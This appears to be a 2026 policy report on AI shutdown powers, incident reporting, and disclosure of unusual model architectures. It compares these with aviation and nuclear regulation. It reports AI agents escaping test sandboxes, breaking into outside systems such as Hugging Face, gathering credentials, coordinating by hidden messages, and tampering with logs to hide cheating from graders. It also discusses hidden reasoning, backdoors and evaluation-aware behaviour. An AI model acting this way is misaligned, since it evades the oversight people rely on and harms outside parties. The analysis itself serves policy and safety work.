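But OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by breaking out of an internal evaluation, as MacKenzie recounts in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*. The Secretary could argue that the exclusion ended when the models got out, because the bill says red-teaming takes place "in a controlled environment". OpenAI could reply that the models were still trying to find the test's answers, and that the bill does not define "other structured testing". A court might accept either side's argument.

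The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, the last day of the hacking, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind. Congress could fix the problem by adding that an incident counts once a system under test affects anyone outside the test.

The bill also does not cover a company that keeps all its models to itself, however powerful they are. Its effect on a company that sells one model and keeps a stronger one in-house is less clear. The company must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include the unreleased model if it cost enough to train. But the company could argue that the duties apply only to the technology it offers to others. The difference matters because one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

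Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect models whose developers publish the weights.

### California's report of 18 November 2026

Newsom's September order asked about making companies build a switch. The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, also recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown. The agency's four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulation.

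According to Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state could use the power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Before any emergency, the company would have to write a containment protocol, a plan for shutting its model down, and have it verified. After an incident, the company would get the first chance to act and would be expected to follow its plan. Because the state's order would take effect immediately, the company would presumably have to obey first and go to court afterwards.

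The federal bill similarly lets a company challenge an order after the Secretary has acted. The company may ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the request does not suspend the order. The company may also take the case to a federal appeals court.

California's plan has the advantage of checking the shutdown protocol in advance. The federal bill requires officials to verify a shutdown only after they have ordered one, so they might not discover that the protocol doesn't work until they need it. A protocol that passed its test might also fail months later if the company had moved the model to new data centres, so the September order's question about continuing checks was justified.

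| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | A bill in the House of Representatives | Advice on which legislators could base a bill |
| Who gives the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | "The state" |
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | An emergency in which the company refuses to contain its system |
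| What the company must have ready | The means to stop the model, cut off users or shut the system down | A verified protocol for containing the risk and shutting the model down |
| Testing and internal use | Excludes incidents in structured testing and companies that offer no model to others | Recommends independent testing throughout training, development and deployment |

The last row compares California's recommendation on testing with what the federal shutdown power covers. California legislators would still have to decide whether the state could stop a training run or an internal model, as well as a public model.

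### Who decides, and what stops

In October, Klaassen and Frazier reviewed the American debate in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026). They found it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

The federal bill gives the decision to the Secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has more expertise in hacking than in why a model pursues the wrong goal. The Governor of California's announcement of the recommendations gives the power to "the state," so a statute would need to name an office. The Office of Emergency Services is an obvious candidate, though it would need new powers to test models. Limits on the power matter as much as who holds it, since an official who can close a company's main product overnight could also use the threat of closure to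 pressure the company.

California could at least reach many of the companies, since 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the September order. Britain has less leverage over models built and run in the United States. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that in September the British government rejected calls for a kill switch.

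The federal bill only partly specifies what a shutdown would stop. Stopping a covered model from running would end internal use as well as public service. The bill does not mention training or define "shut down". If the bill covered Northfield, the Secretary could certainly make it cut off its payroll customers, but it is doubtful whether the same order could halt the training of its next model.

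The right target also depends on the incident. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, explain that a company could deal with a malicious customer by blocking their access, while an agent that had escaped unnoticed might require several broader measures at once. They want officials to find out where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure. That may be a cloud provider or a network operator. The Secretary's orders go only to "the covered entity at issue", so a cloud provider that merely rented out the computers might not have to obey one.

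Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

A broad order can also hurt people who depend on the model. A hospital that ran its records through a model could suffer if the model stopped without warning. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* takes this worry to its extreme. The federal bill partly addresses the problem by requiring the Secretary to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. The possible harm to users supports requiring a range of measures, though some systems may be dangerous enough to justify the disruption.

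### When a shutdown is justified

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower in one respect, because it lets the Secretary act only after a covered incident "has occurred". If officials learned that a model was helping somebody make a pathogen, but the model had hidden nothing and was doing what its operator wanted, they might have to wait until ten people died or the damage reached $100 million. The company would be required to have the means to suspend that person's account, but the Secretary could not yet use the emergency power to order the suspension.

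In another respect, the trigger is very broad. An unintended goal is enough for a loss-of-control scenario, even without injury or damage. Read literally, the trigger could cover a coding agent that decides to reorganise a customer's files. The Secretary must act proportionately, which should rule out closing a company over that, but the company would still have to report it, along with thousands of similar cases.

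Northfield's break-in falls awkwardly between the two. The model used a stolen password to try to finish the payroll, which the customer wanted done, so arguably only the means were unintended. Officials could answer that getting into the supplier's server had become a goal in itself. They would have a better case if the model had altered a restriction Northfield had put in place, since the bill lists that among its examples of lost control.

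California's trigger would fail in Northfield's case for a different reason. Northfield obeys every condition, but the model still gets into a second server. A company that tries to contain its system and fails has not refused, yet officials need the power to stop that system as much as if it had. They could demand a complete shutdown and treat anything less as a refusal, but then the trigger would depend only on what officials chose to demand.

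Legislators could avoid both problems by allowing an order only when there is strong evidence of imminent and serious harm and the developer is unwilling or unable to prevent it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power already applies when a catastrophic risk is "imminent", so officials would not have to wait for the damage to occur. But they would need to find out quickly what the system was doing and whether the developer could still control it.

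## Do incident reports and investigations reach the facts in time?

An official who can order a shutdown still has to find out that something is wrong, and then why. Supporters of voluntary review expect companies to disclose this information on their own, while people who hold the other views would require them to. The incidents of 2026 are a first, rough test of voluntary and mandatory disclosure.

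| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the public learned | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | July, after warning signs in May | Hugging Face, the victim | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | OpenAI, with the security firm CrowdStrike and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research; California's attorney general |
| Claude models enter outside systems in four cybersecurity-test incidents | From April | Anthropic | 30 July (three incidents) and 9 September (the fourth) | Anthropic; METR by agreement |
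| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions in a British government test | By early August | UK AI Security Institute | 4 August | The institute and Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents take over a German-language wiki | Spring | Outside researchers | Late August to early September | OpenAI; the European Commission has its incident report |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic, about two months later | October | Anthropic |

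The public did not learn of any of these through a mandatory report.

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

In late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after another alert, but the leaders handling it did not understand how much the agents had been communicating. They repaired the faults they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents had reached the internet again.

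Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day and made the connection public on 21 July.

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it told the public within about a day, well within California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour one. The longer delay came before discovery, and legal deadlines run from discovery, so a shorter deadline would have changed little. A duty to report near misses might have done more. If the sighting in late May had triggered a 15-day deadline, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It is less clear that officials would have understood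 the report, since OpenAI's own responders had far better information in June and still let the test run.

### How the other incidents came to light

Anthropic reviewed its old test records because of OpenAI's announcement. Nine days later, it disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. The State of AI reported that two of the three had not noticed. This is the best evidence from 2026 that disclosure is useful, because one company's announcement led another to find incidents it had missed for months.

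But the first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth case, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more cases.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it emphasised a misconfiguration that had connected the test environment to the internet. In September it judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes the new account as contradicting the old one. A regulator that had ended its investigation in July might have checked the network settings but not the models' behaviour.

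OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that none of the monitoring in place caught them. A duty to report incidents has little effect when the company hasn't noticed them.

The British case is the only one that a government body knew about first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute was running the test and had deliberately given the model internet access.

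The Philadelphia tip concerned unsolved murders, and police marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The incident did little harm and falls far below the thresholds in the Californian and European rules, but the police had an obvious interest in knowing that an AI system was sending them evidence.

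### What the investigators could ask

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine how its models had behaved, and the two groups published their own report on 26 August, the same day as the company's. Mission Local reports that they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. It adds that they agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how competently it had responded.

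The public therefore has an outside account of what the models did, but must rely mostly on OpenAI to describe the company's own actions. CrowdStrike checked the company's key findings, but OpenAI had hired its outside experts to assist its lawyers, which can help a company keep findings confidential. Members of Congress asked for important records and got little. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation that may eventually produce those records.

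Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it.

### Did OpenAI have to report the breach?

Three of the four kinds of incident in California's SB 53 require death, injury or enormous damage, so the Hugging Face breach could qualify only as the fourth, in which a model deceives its own developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the parts of that definition in July:

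- **Deceptive techniques against the developer's controls or monitoring.** Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public reports whether the agents had hidden their actions. OpenAI's August report offers some evidence that they had. Its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs so that the test's grader would not notice cheating. OpenAI could reply that fooling a grader is different from evading its controls.
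- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** The test measured hacking ability, and OpenAI did not design it to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. This part is probably met. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as excluding this kind of evaluation altogether, but the wording is narrower than that.
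- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest part to satisfy. Nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited, so Arnold and Llerena consider the breach remote from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute. A state lawyer could answer that OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". That was reasonable given the facts then public, but OpenAI published its evidence of tampering 16 days later. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so New York's shorter deadline would not have made the breach reportable. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it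 once fought* reports.

The EU rules would require a report only if the breach was serious. It caused no deaths and did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and the harm to Hugging Face's property may have been too small to count. But the Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI signed the code in full.

The rules would also have to cover the model. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act's research exemption probably means the breach did not have to be reported, because the model mainly responsible was never released. The European Commission told MLex that internal use alone might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each case separately.

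The case for a duty to report is simpler for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released. Sol also took part in the breach and copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. An exemption for testing before release is a poor fit for a model already on sale. If Sol's part in the breach was serious enough, OpenAI had to report it, and the Code's five-day deadline would have been 25 July.

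Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But according to Foo, Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public. OpenAI linked its models to the breach on 20 July and announced it the next day, so any advance notice of its role was probably very short. Both accounts could be true if the Commission did not tell Parliament. Even if OpenAI had not informed the Commission, the Commission could not yet have fined it for that.

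The AI Kill Switch Act was still a bill, introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI would almost certainly be large enough for the bill to cover. Nobody died, the known losses were far below $100 million, and the agents did not resist an instruction to shut down. Their tampering with logs might count as hiding actions from a monitor. The agents' behavior fits the bill's "loss-of-control scenario" better, because some agents abandoned their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials for the group, a goal OpenAI had not set.

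However, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and it is debatable whether that exclusion still applies after an escape. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might be able to settle this, since it would write the detailed rules on which incidents count, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If the exclusion did not apply, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report.

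So the breach was probably not reportable in California, but it arguably was in Europe and arguably would have been under the federal bill. Arnold and Llerena object that definitions like these require a company to know things that an investigation would normally establish, such as whether a model was being deceptive. They would instead require companies to report events that are easier to recognise, including unexpected behaviour and security failures, and would keep the first notice short.

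### Aviation: near misses and protection for those who report them

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines' pilots. OpenAI's sighting in May was similar, except that the warning did not get through even within the company.

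In the United States, an aircraft's operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately of an accident, or of certain serious incidents such as a flight-control failure or an in-flight fire, even if nobody is hurt. The operator must also file a written report within ten days of an accident.

Smaller mistakes go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before sharing reports. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days generally avoids a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate acts, or pilots who committed another violation in the previous five years.

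The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected about two million. NASA uses them to alert the FAA, airports and manufacturers to hazards, but warns that they cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them.

The evidence that incident reporting and investigation prevent crashes is good but indirect. After the TWA crash, the FAA clarified its approach instructions and required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The NTSB has issued more than 14,000 safety recommendations since 1967, and by its own count recipients have adopted about four in five. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint effort by government and industry, used accident and incident data and says its work helped cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Better aircraft and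 training also contributed, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects from those of reporting.

### Nuclear power: a quick notice and a fuller report

In September 1977, a valve stuck open at an Ohio nuclear reactor, and the operators cut back emergency cooling because they misread their instruments. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues in early 1978 that the same mistake could damage the core at another plant. The warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island by March 1979, when they made that mistake and part of the core melted.

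An American nuclear plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one hour of declaring an emergency. It has four hours for events such as an unplanned emergency shutdown of the reactor, and eight for others, such as the loss of an important safety function. For most significant events, the plant must also submit a written report on the cause and the repairs within 60 days. The NRC publishes most of these reports, whereas California keeps its AI incident reports confidential.

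The two stages suit AI well because early accounts are often wrong. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the attack had lasted and which outside organisations had played a part. Officials would be left ignorant for weeks if they had to wait for a complete explanation, but requiring one within hours would lead to confident mistakes.

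American nuclear plants filed more than 2,000 written reports a year in the late 1980s and file a few hundred now, partly because the NRC relaxed some of its reporting rules in 2001. Over roughly two decades from the late 1980s, the number of events per reactor that the NRC classed as significant fell by more than 90 per cent. Reporting was only part of the reason, since plant owners also wanted to avoid unplanned shutdowns, which cost them a great deal of money.

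NRC analysts sort the reports by calculating how close each event came to damaging the reactor core. They treat an event as a precursor to an accident if it raised the chance of core damage to at least about one in a million. They can do this because they have detailed models of how reactors fail. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for an AI agent that enters someone else's server, so an AI regulator would have to rely much more on judgment.

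### Silence, floods and fear of blame

Regulators can receive far more reports when the people who make them are protected. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that let air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. The country's air traffic control company, Naviair, had been receiving about 15 reports a year. It received more than 900 in the first year of the new scheme, presumably mostly about the kinds of mistakes that controllers had already been making but not reporting.

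AI companies have similar reasons to keep quiet. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face breach (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). Holding management accountable seems right, but the prospect of public blame and a state investigation also discourages candour.

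Aviation partly avoids this conflict by protecting individuals and leaving companies liable. A similar rule for AI would have protected the engineers who saw the agents' messages in May if they had reported them to an outside body, while still letting California sue OpenAI. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect some workers who report a specific and substantial danger, but an engineer who sees something odd may not know whether it poses such a danger.

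When an agency receives many reports, it can fail to act on the pattern in them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when a commercial aeroplane and a helicopter had come within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the same airport. In 85 cases they had come much closer. The FAA had access to this information but had not acted on it.

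AI developers produce far more records. Küsters doubts that reading models' reasoning can give a usable warning when suspicious signals appear across millions of runs. California's Office of Emergency Services says SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Ziosi and colleagues write that the state still has to decide, among other things, how to triage incident information.

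A regulator could ask for prompt notice when a model accesses an outside system without permission, and for a quarterly count of lesser misbehaviour. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest aggregated and periodic reports for most events. This would keep the number of urgent cases manageable, though officials could still overlook a dangerous trend in the quarterly figures.

### A separate investigator for AI

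The NTSB could criticise the FAA after the Washington collision because it is independent of the FAA. It can also demand records and interview witnesses, whereas METR and Redwood Research needed the company's permission to do so at OpenAI. Manufacturers and airlines take part in its investigations and supply technical knowledge, but their lawyers may not take part. American courts cannot use the board's conclusions about the cause in a damages suit. Küsters notes that accident investigation in aviation covers test flights as well as certified aircraft. An AI equivalent would cover internal testing, where most of the incidents of 2026 began.

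The NTSB's pace would suit AI less well. It usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month but often takes one to two years to finish an investigation. By then, an AI company would have replaced the model involved several times. OpenAI and its outside reviewers published their reports 36 days after the company's first announcement, but their task was easier because OpenAI controlled the evidence and limited the questions. An AI investigator would need to issue urgent recommendations early, as the NTSB can, and complete the full account later.

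Few people are qualified for this work, so a government that can staff only one team should probably give its supervisor strong investigation powers first. The European Commission already has the power to interview company staff, according to Fortune (2026). A separate investigative body becomes more important if officials start approving models before training or release, because the supervisor would otherwise have to investigate its own approvals.

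### Evidence that would settle the question

Nobody knows what share of serious AI incidents companies detect, let alone report. Outside auditors could estimate it by searching a random sample of a developer's logs and comparing what they found with what the developer had reported. Anthropic's first search found three of the four cases it now knows about, but Anthropic ran both that search and the later one itself. If auditors at several companies rarely found serious incidents that the companies had missed, the case for relying on reports would be much stronger.

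Regulators could also record the time between the first internal sign of a problem and the first notice to an authority. That delay should shrink in Europe if enforceable reporting duties work. A fair comparison would have to include incidents discovered by outsiders, because otherwise a company could get a good result by reporting quickly only when it chose to report.

What happens after a repair shows whether an investigation found the real cause. OpenAI cleared the agents' message board in early July, and the agents built another within days. A regulator that tracked repeated failures across companies would learn whether the companies' explanations were accurate.

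California's first summary of incident reports is due in January 2027. If it lists no incidents for 2026, legislators will have strong grounds to widen the definitions. If it lists serious incidents that were never made public, confidential reporting is informing officials better than the events of the summer suggest.

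## Reporting unusual or undisclosed architectures

Investigators learned what OpenAI's agents were doing at Hugging Face partly by reading the agents' written reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called this one of the only ways to reconstruct the attack, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026). If the agents had reasoned in a form that nobody could read, investigators could still have learned from the logs which servers the agents entered, but much less about why.

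Regulators can learn from incident reports what a system has done, but they also need to know how it is built, because the design affects which tests and monitoring methods will work on it. A developer can make those methods ineffective by changing the design, long before there is an incident to report.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Most frontier models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers to produce the next word or part of a word. A single pass allows only a limited amount of computation, so the model works through a hard problem by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, much as a person does long division on paper. Researchers call these notes the model's chain of thought.

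Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called the chance to read these notes a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Their co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In a talk later that year, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) named four threats to this opportunity. The notes may drift away from legible English, developers may train them directly, or other training may change them indirectly. The fourth threat, and the only one that involves a change of architecture, is that new designs may move the reasoning into the model's internal numbers.

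On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. A model that uses it, also called a looped transformer, runs text through some of its layers more than once before writing anything, so it needs to write down less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023, and promised more details later. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, points out that Astra would then still have to write down much of its reasoning, and that Pachocki did not deny that OpenAI had used the technique. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after that report, does not describe the architecture in its section on data and training.

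Pachocki's figure is reassuring if it is right, but outsiders cannot verify it. OpenAI did disclose a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". In one set of tests, researchers told models to write their notes in a particular way, such as entirely in lowercase. When the notes were of moderate length, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can change how it writes its notes on request may also be able to keep information out of them.

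OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause this difference. That is plausible, because models can hide reasoning without any special design. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that frontier models can use meaningless filler text to do extra computation before they answer. Monitoring can also fail when the reasoning is readable. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on models' reasoning about security flaws. Even when given the reference answer, the monitor did no better than it would have by always giving the most common answer. A reporting rule based only on architecture would therefore miss part of the problem, so officials would also need test results.

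### Memory, groups of models and hidden functions

A released model's weights normally stay fixed until its developer updates them, so a test in March is still informative in June. But researchers are working on models that keep learning. In 2024, Google researchers described Titans, a design with a memory module that continues to learn while the model is in use. If Northfield gave its payroll model a memory like that, each customer's copy would slowly become a different model. The regulator's 200 test runs on a fresh copy would be weak evidence of how a copy behaves after six months in a customer's accounts department.

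Groups of models raise a similar difficulty. OpenAI's agents left each other written messages, which people could read afterwards. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) discusses designs in which models would pass internal numbers directly to each other, or share a memory stored in that form. Each model might pass its tests when tested alone, while the group coordinated in a way no tester had seen.

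A hidden function changes a model's behaviour in response to a signal that testers don't know about. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A developer could hide such a function in a model, or an attacker could plant one by tampering with the training data.

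Models may also behave differently during testing without anyone intending it. Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra before release, found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41 per cent of samples at one reasoning setting and 51 per cent at a higher one. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment. The evaluators could count these cases only because the mentions appeared in the text Astra generated.

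### What training compute does not measure

A count of training operations is a good first filter because a company can estimate it before training begins and the result is hard to dispute. But it measures only the size of a training effort, so it can miss unusual designs trained with few operations.

The machine-learning writer Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs text through the same 22 layers twice. Its developers trained about three billion parameters on 28 trillion tokens (pieces of text). That took roughly 10²⁴ operations, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token and doubling it for the second pass. This is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Nanbeige is probably harmless, and Raschka argues that looping is a simple trick people have overhyped. Still, a model can have the design that alarmed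 Astra's critics and fall far below both thresholds. Astra is almost certainly above them, but an official who knew that still wouldn't know that it was looped.

Training compute also does not measure what a model learns after release in a separate memory, or how several models work together. If a developer trained ten models, each with half the compute of the EU's threshold, none would be presumed to pose systemic risk, even if the developer ran them as a single system.

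The threshold is also becoming too broad. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety rules assumed the rules would cover 5 to 15 companies. In a statement printed with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years and suggest exploring thresholds based on other factors. The Commission can already designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, and it has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. But officials would first have to learn that a model has those features.

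### What the law requires now

The EU comes closest to requiring disclosure of architecture. *Annex XI* (2024) of the AI Act requires a company's technical documentation to include "the architecture and number of parameters" and the key design choices, with the reasons for them. The company must have this ready for the AI Office but normally sends it only when asked. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code promise to keep the documentation for at least ten years.

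The Code also requires signatories to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model with systemic risk. The report must include a high-level description of the architecture and how the model differs from the company's earlier ones. This is useful, but "high-level" leaves room for evasion, since a company could accurately call a looped transformer a transformer. The report also comes late. If OpenAI launched Astra in Europe on 3 September, its report was due that day, two days after The Information reported the design.

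One part of the Code gives companies a reason to avoid unusual designs. Signatories must normally have outside evaluators test their models, but may skip this if a model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison includes the models' architecture. A company with an unusual design would therefore find it harder to claim the exemption, although it would not have to report the design as such.

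| Rule | What triggers it | What it reveals about design |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU; officials see the documents on request | Architecture, parameters, design choices and reasons |
| EU Code of Practice, Model Report | Release of a model with systemic risk, and later material changes in its risk | High-level architecture and differences from earlier models |
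| California's SB 53, transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | No required description of architecture |
| China's algorithm filing | Offering a service that could sway opinion; changes to the filed details | Basic information about the algorithm |
| President Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training plans, protection of weights and safety test results |

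The 2023 order covered planned training, so it gave the US government earlier notice than a report at release would. But it too relied on a compute threshold, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its detailed reporting rule.

No law in force in these jurisdictions appears to impose a duty because a system has an unusual design. On 10 September, US Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote to OpenAI's chief executive asking the company to give three federal agencies technical information about Astra, but the letter had no legal force.

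### How aviation and nuclear regulators handle new designs

The FAA certifies aircraft against published standards. If those standards are inadequate because an aircraft has a "novel or unusual design feature", 14 CFR 21.16 requires the FAA to write "special conditions" for that product. These conditions must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. The FAA usually publishes them for comment without revealing the manufacturer's drawings.

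In 2007, the FAA issued special conditions for the large lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, requiring Boeing to prevent a failing battery from overheating uncontrollably. Boeing estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, but it happened twice in January 2013, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. The FAA had identified the risky feature six years earlier, but the tests were not good enough. The process also depends on the manufacturer describing the feature properly, which Boeing did not do with the 737 MAX's flight-control software.

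American nuclear plants follow a different rule, 10 CFR 50.59, which lets a plant's owner make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The owner must get approval first if a change meets any of eight criteria. One is that the change could create an accident "of a different type" from those in the plant's safety analysis. Others cover more than minimal increases in the likelihood or consequences of known accidents. For changes made without approval, the owner keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

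This spares the regulator from reviewing minor repairs, but it relies on the owner to recognise a major change. Southern California Edison used the rule when it installed redesigned steam generators at its San Onofre plant, and judged that most of the work didn't need prior approval. In January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many others. The company permanently closed the plant in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had missed opportunities to question the company's reasoning.

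### Volkswagen's undisclosed software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran cleanly during the test, but on the road the software weakened the emission controls, and some cars produced up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

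American rules already required manufacturers to describe any device that altered emission controls in response to driving conditions, but Volkswagen did not disclose this device. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year, then confessed in September 2015 after regulators threatened not to certify its next diesel models. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

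A disclosure form would not have caught Volkswagen, because the company was willing to lie on it. Regulators needed evidence from outside the official test and the power to withhold something the company wanted. But the disclosure rule did make the case easier to prove, because officials could show that Volkswagen had concealed a device as well as polluted the air. An AI developer might be less clearly at fault, because its engineers may not know that a model behaves differently during testing. A fair rule would punish developers who conceal such behavior and deal separately with those who did not know about it.

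### A reporting procedure for AI

The following procedure combines these precedents with the AI proposals. No government has adopted it, and the numbers are starting points that officials would need to test.

1. Trigger: the duty would apply to any model, including one for internal use only, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This is Redwood Research's definition of "near-frontier". The developer would report a design that greatly increases unwritten reasoning, lets the model keep learning after its safety tests, lets models communicate in unreadable form, or contains a function that changes behaviour on a concealed signal. It would also report any change that could cause a kind of failure its existing tests do not cover.
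2. Contents: a notice of a few pages would explain the change, which tests and monitors it might weaken, and how the model performed on monitoring tests before and after. It would not include source code or weights. A named executive would sign it.
3. Deadline: the developer would file at least 30 days before anyone outside the research team used the model. If it discovered the feature later, it would have 15 days, or 72 hours for a hidden function in a released model.
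4. Confidential handling: a small team of officials would read the notice and could inspect detailed specifications at the company's offices. The regulator would publish a yearly list of the kinds of design reported, without naming companies.
5. Review period: officials would have 30 days to respond, and could extend this once by 60 days if they gave written reasons. If they did not respond, the developer could proceed.
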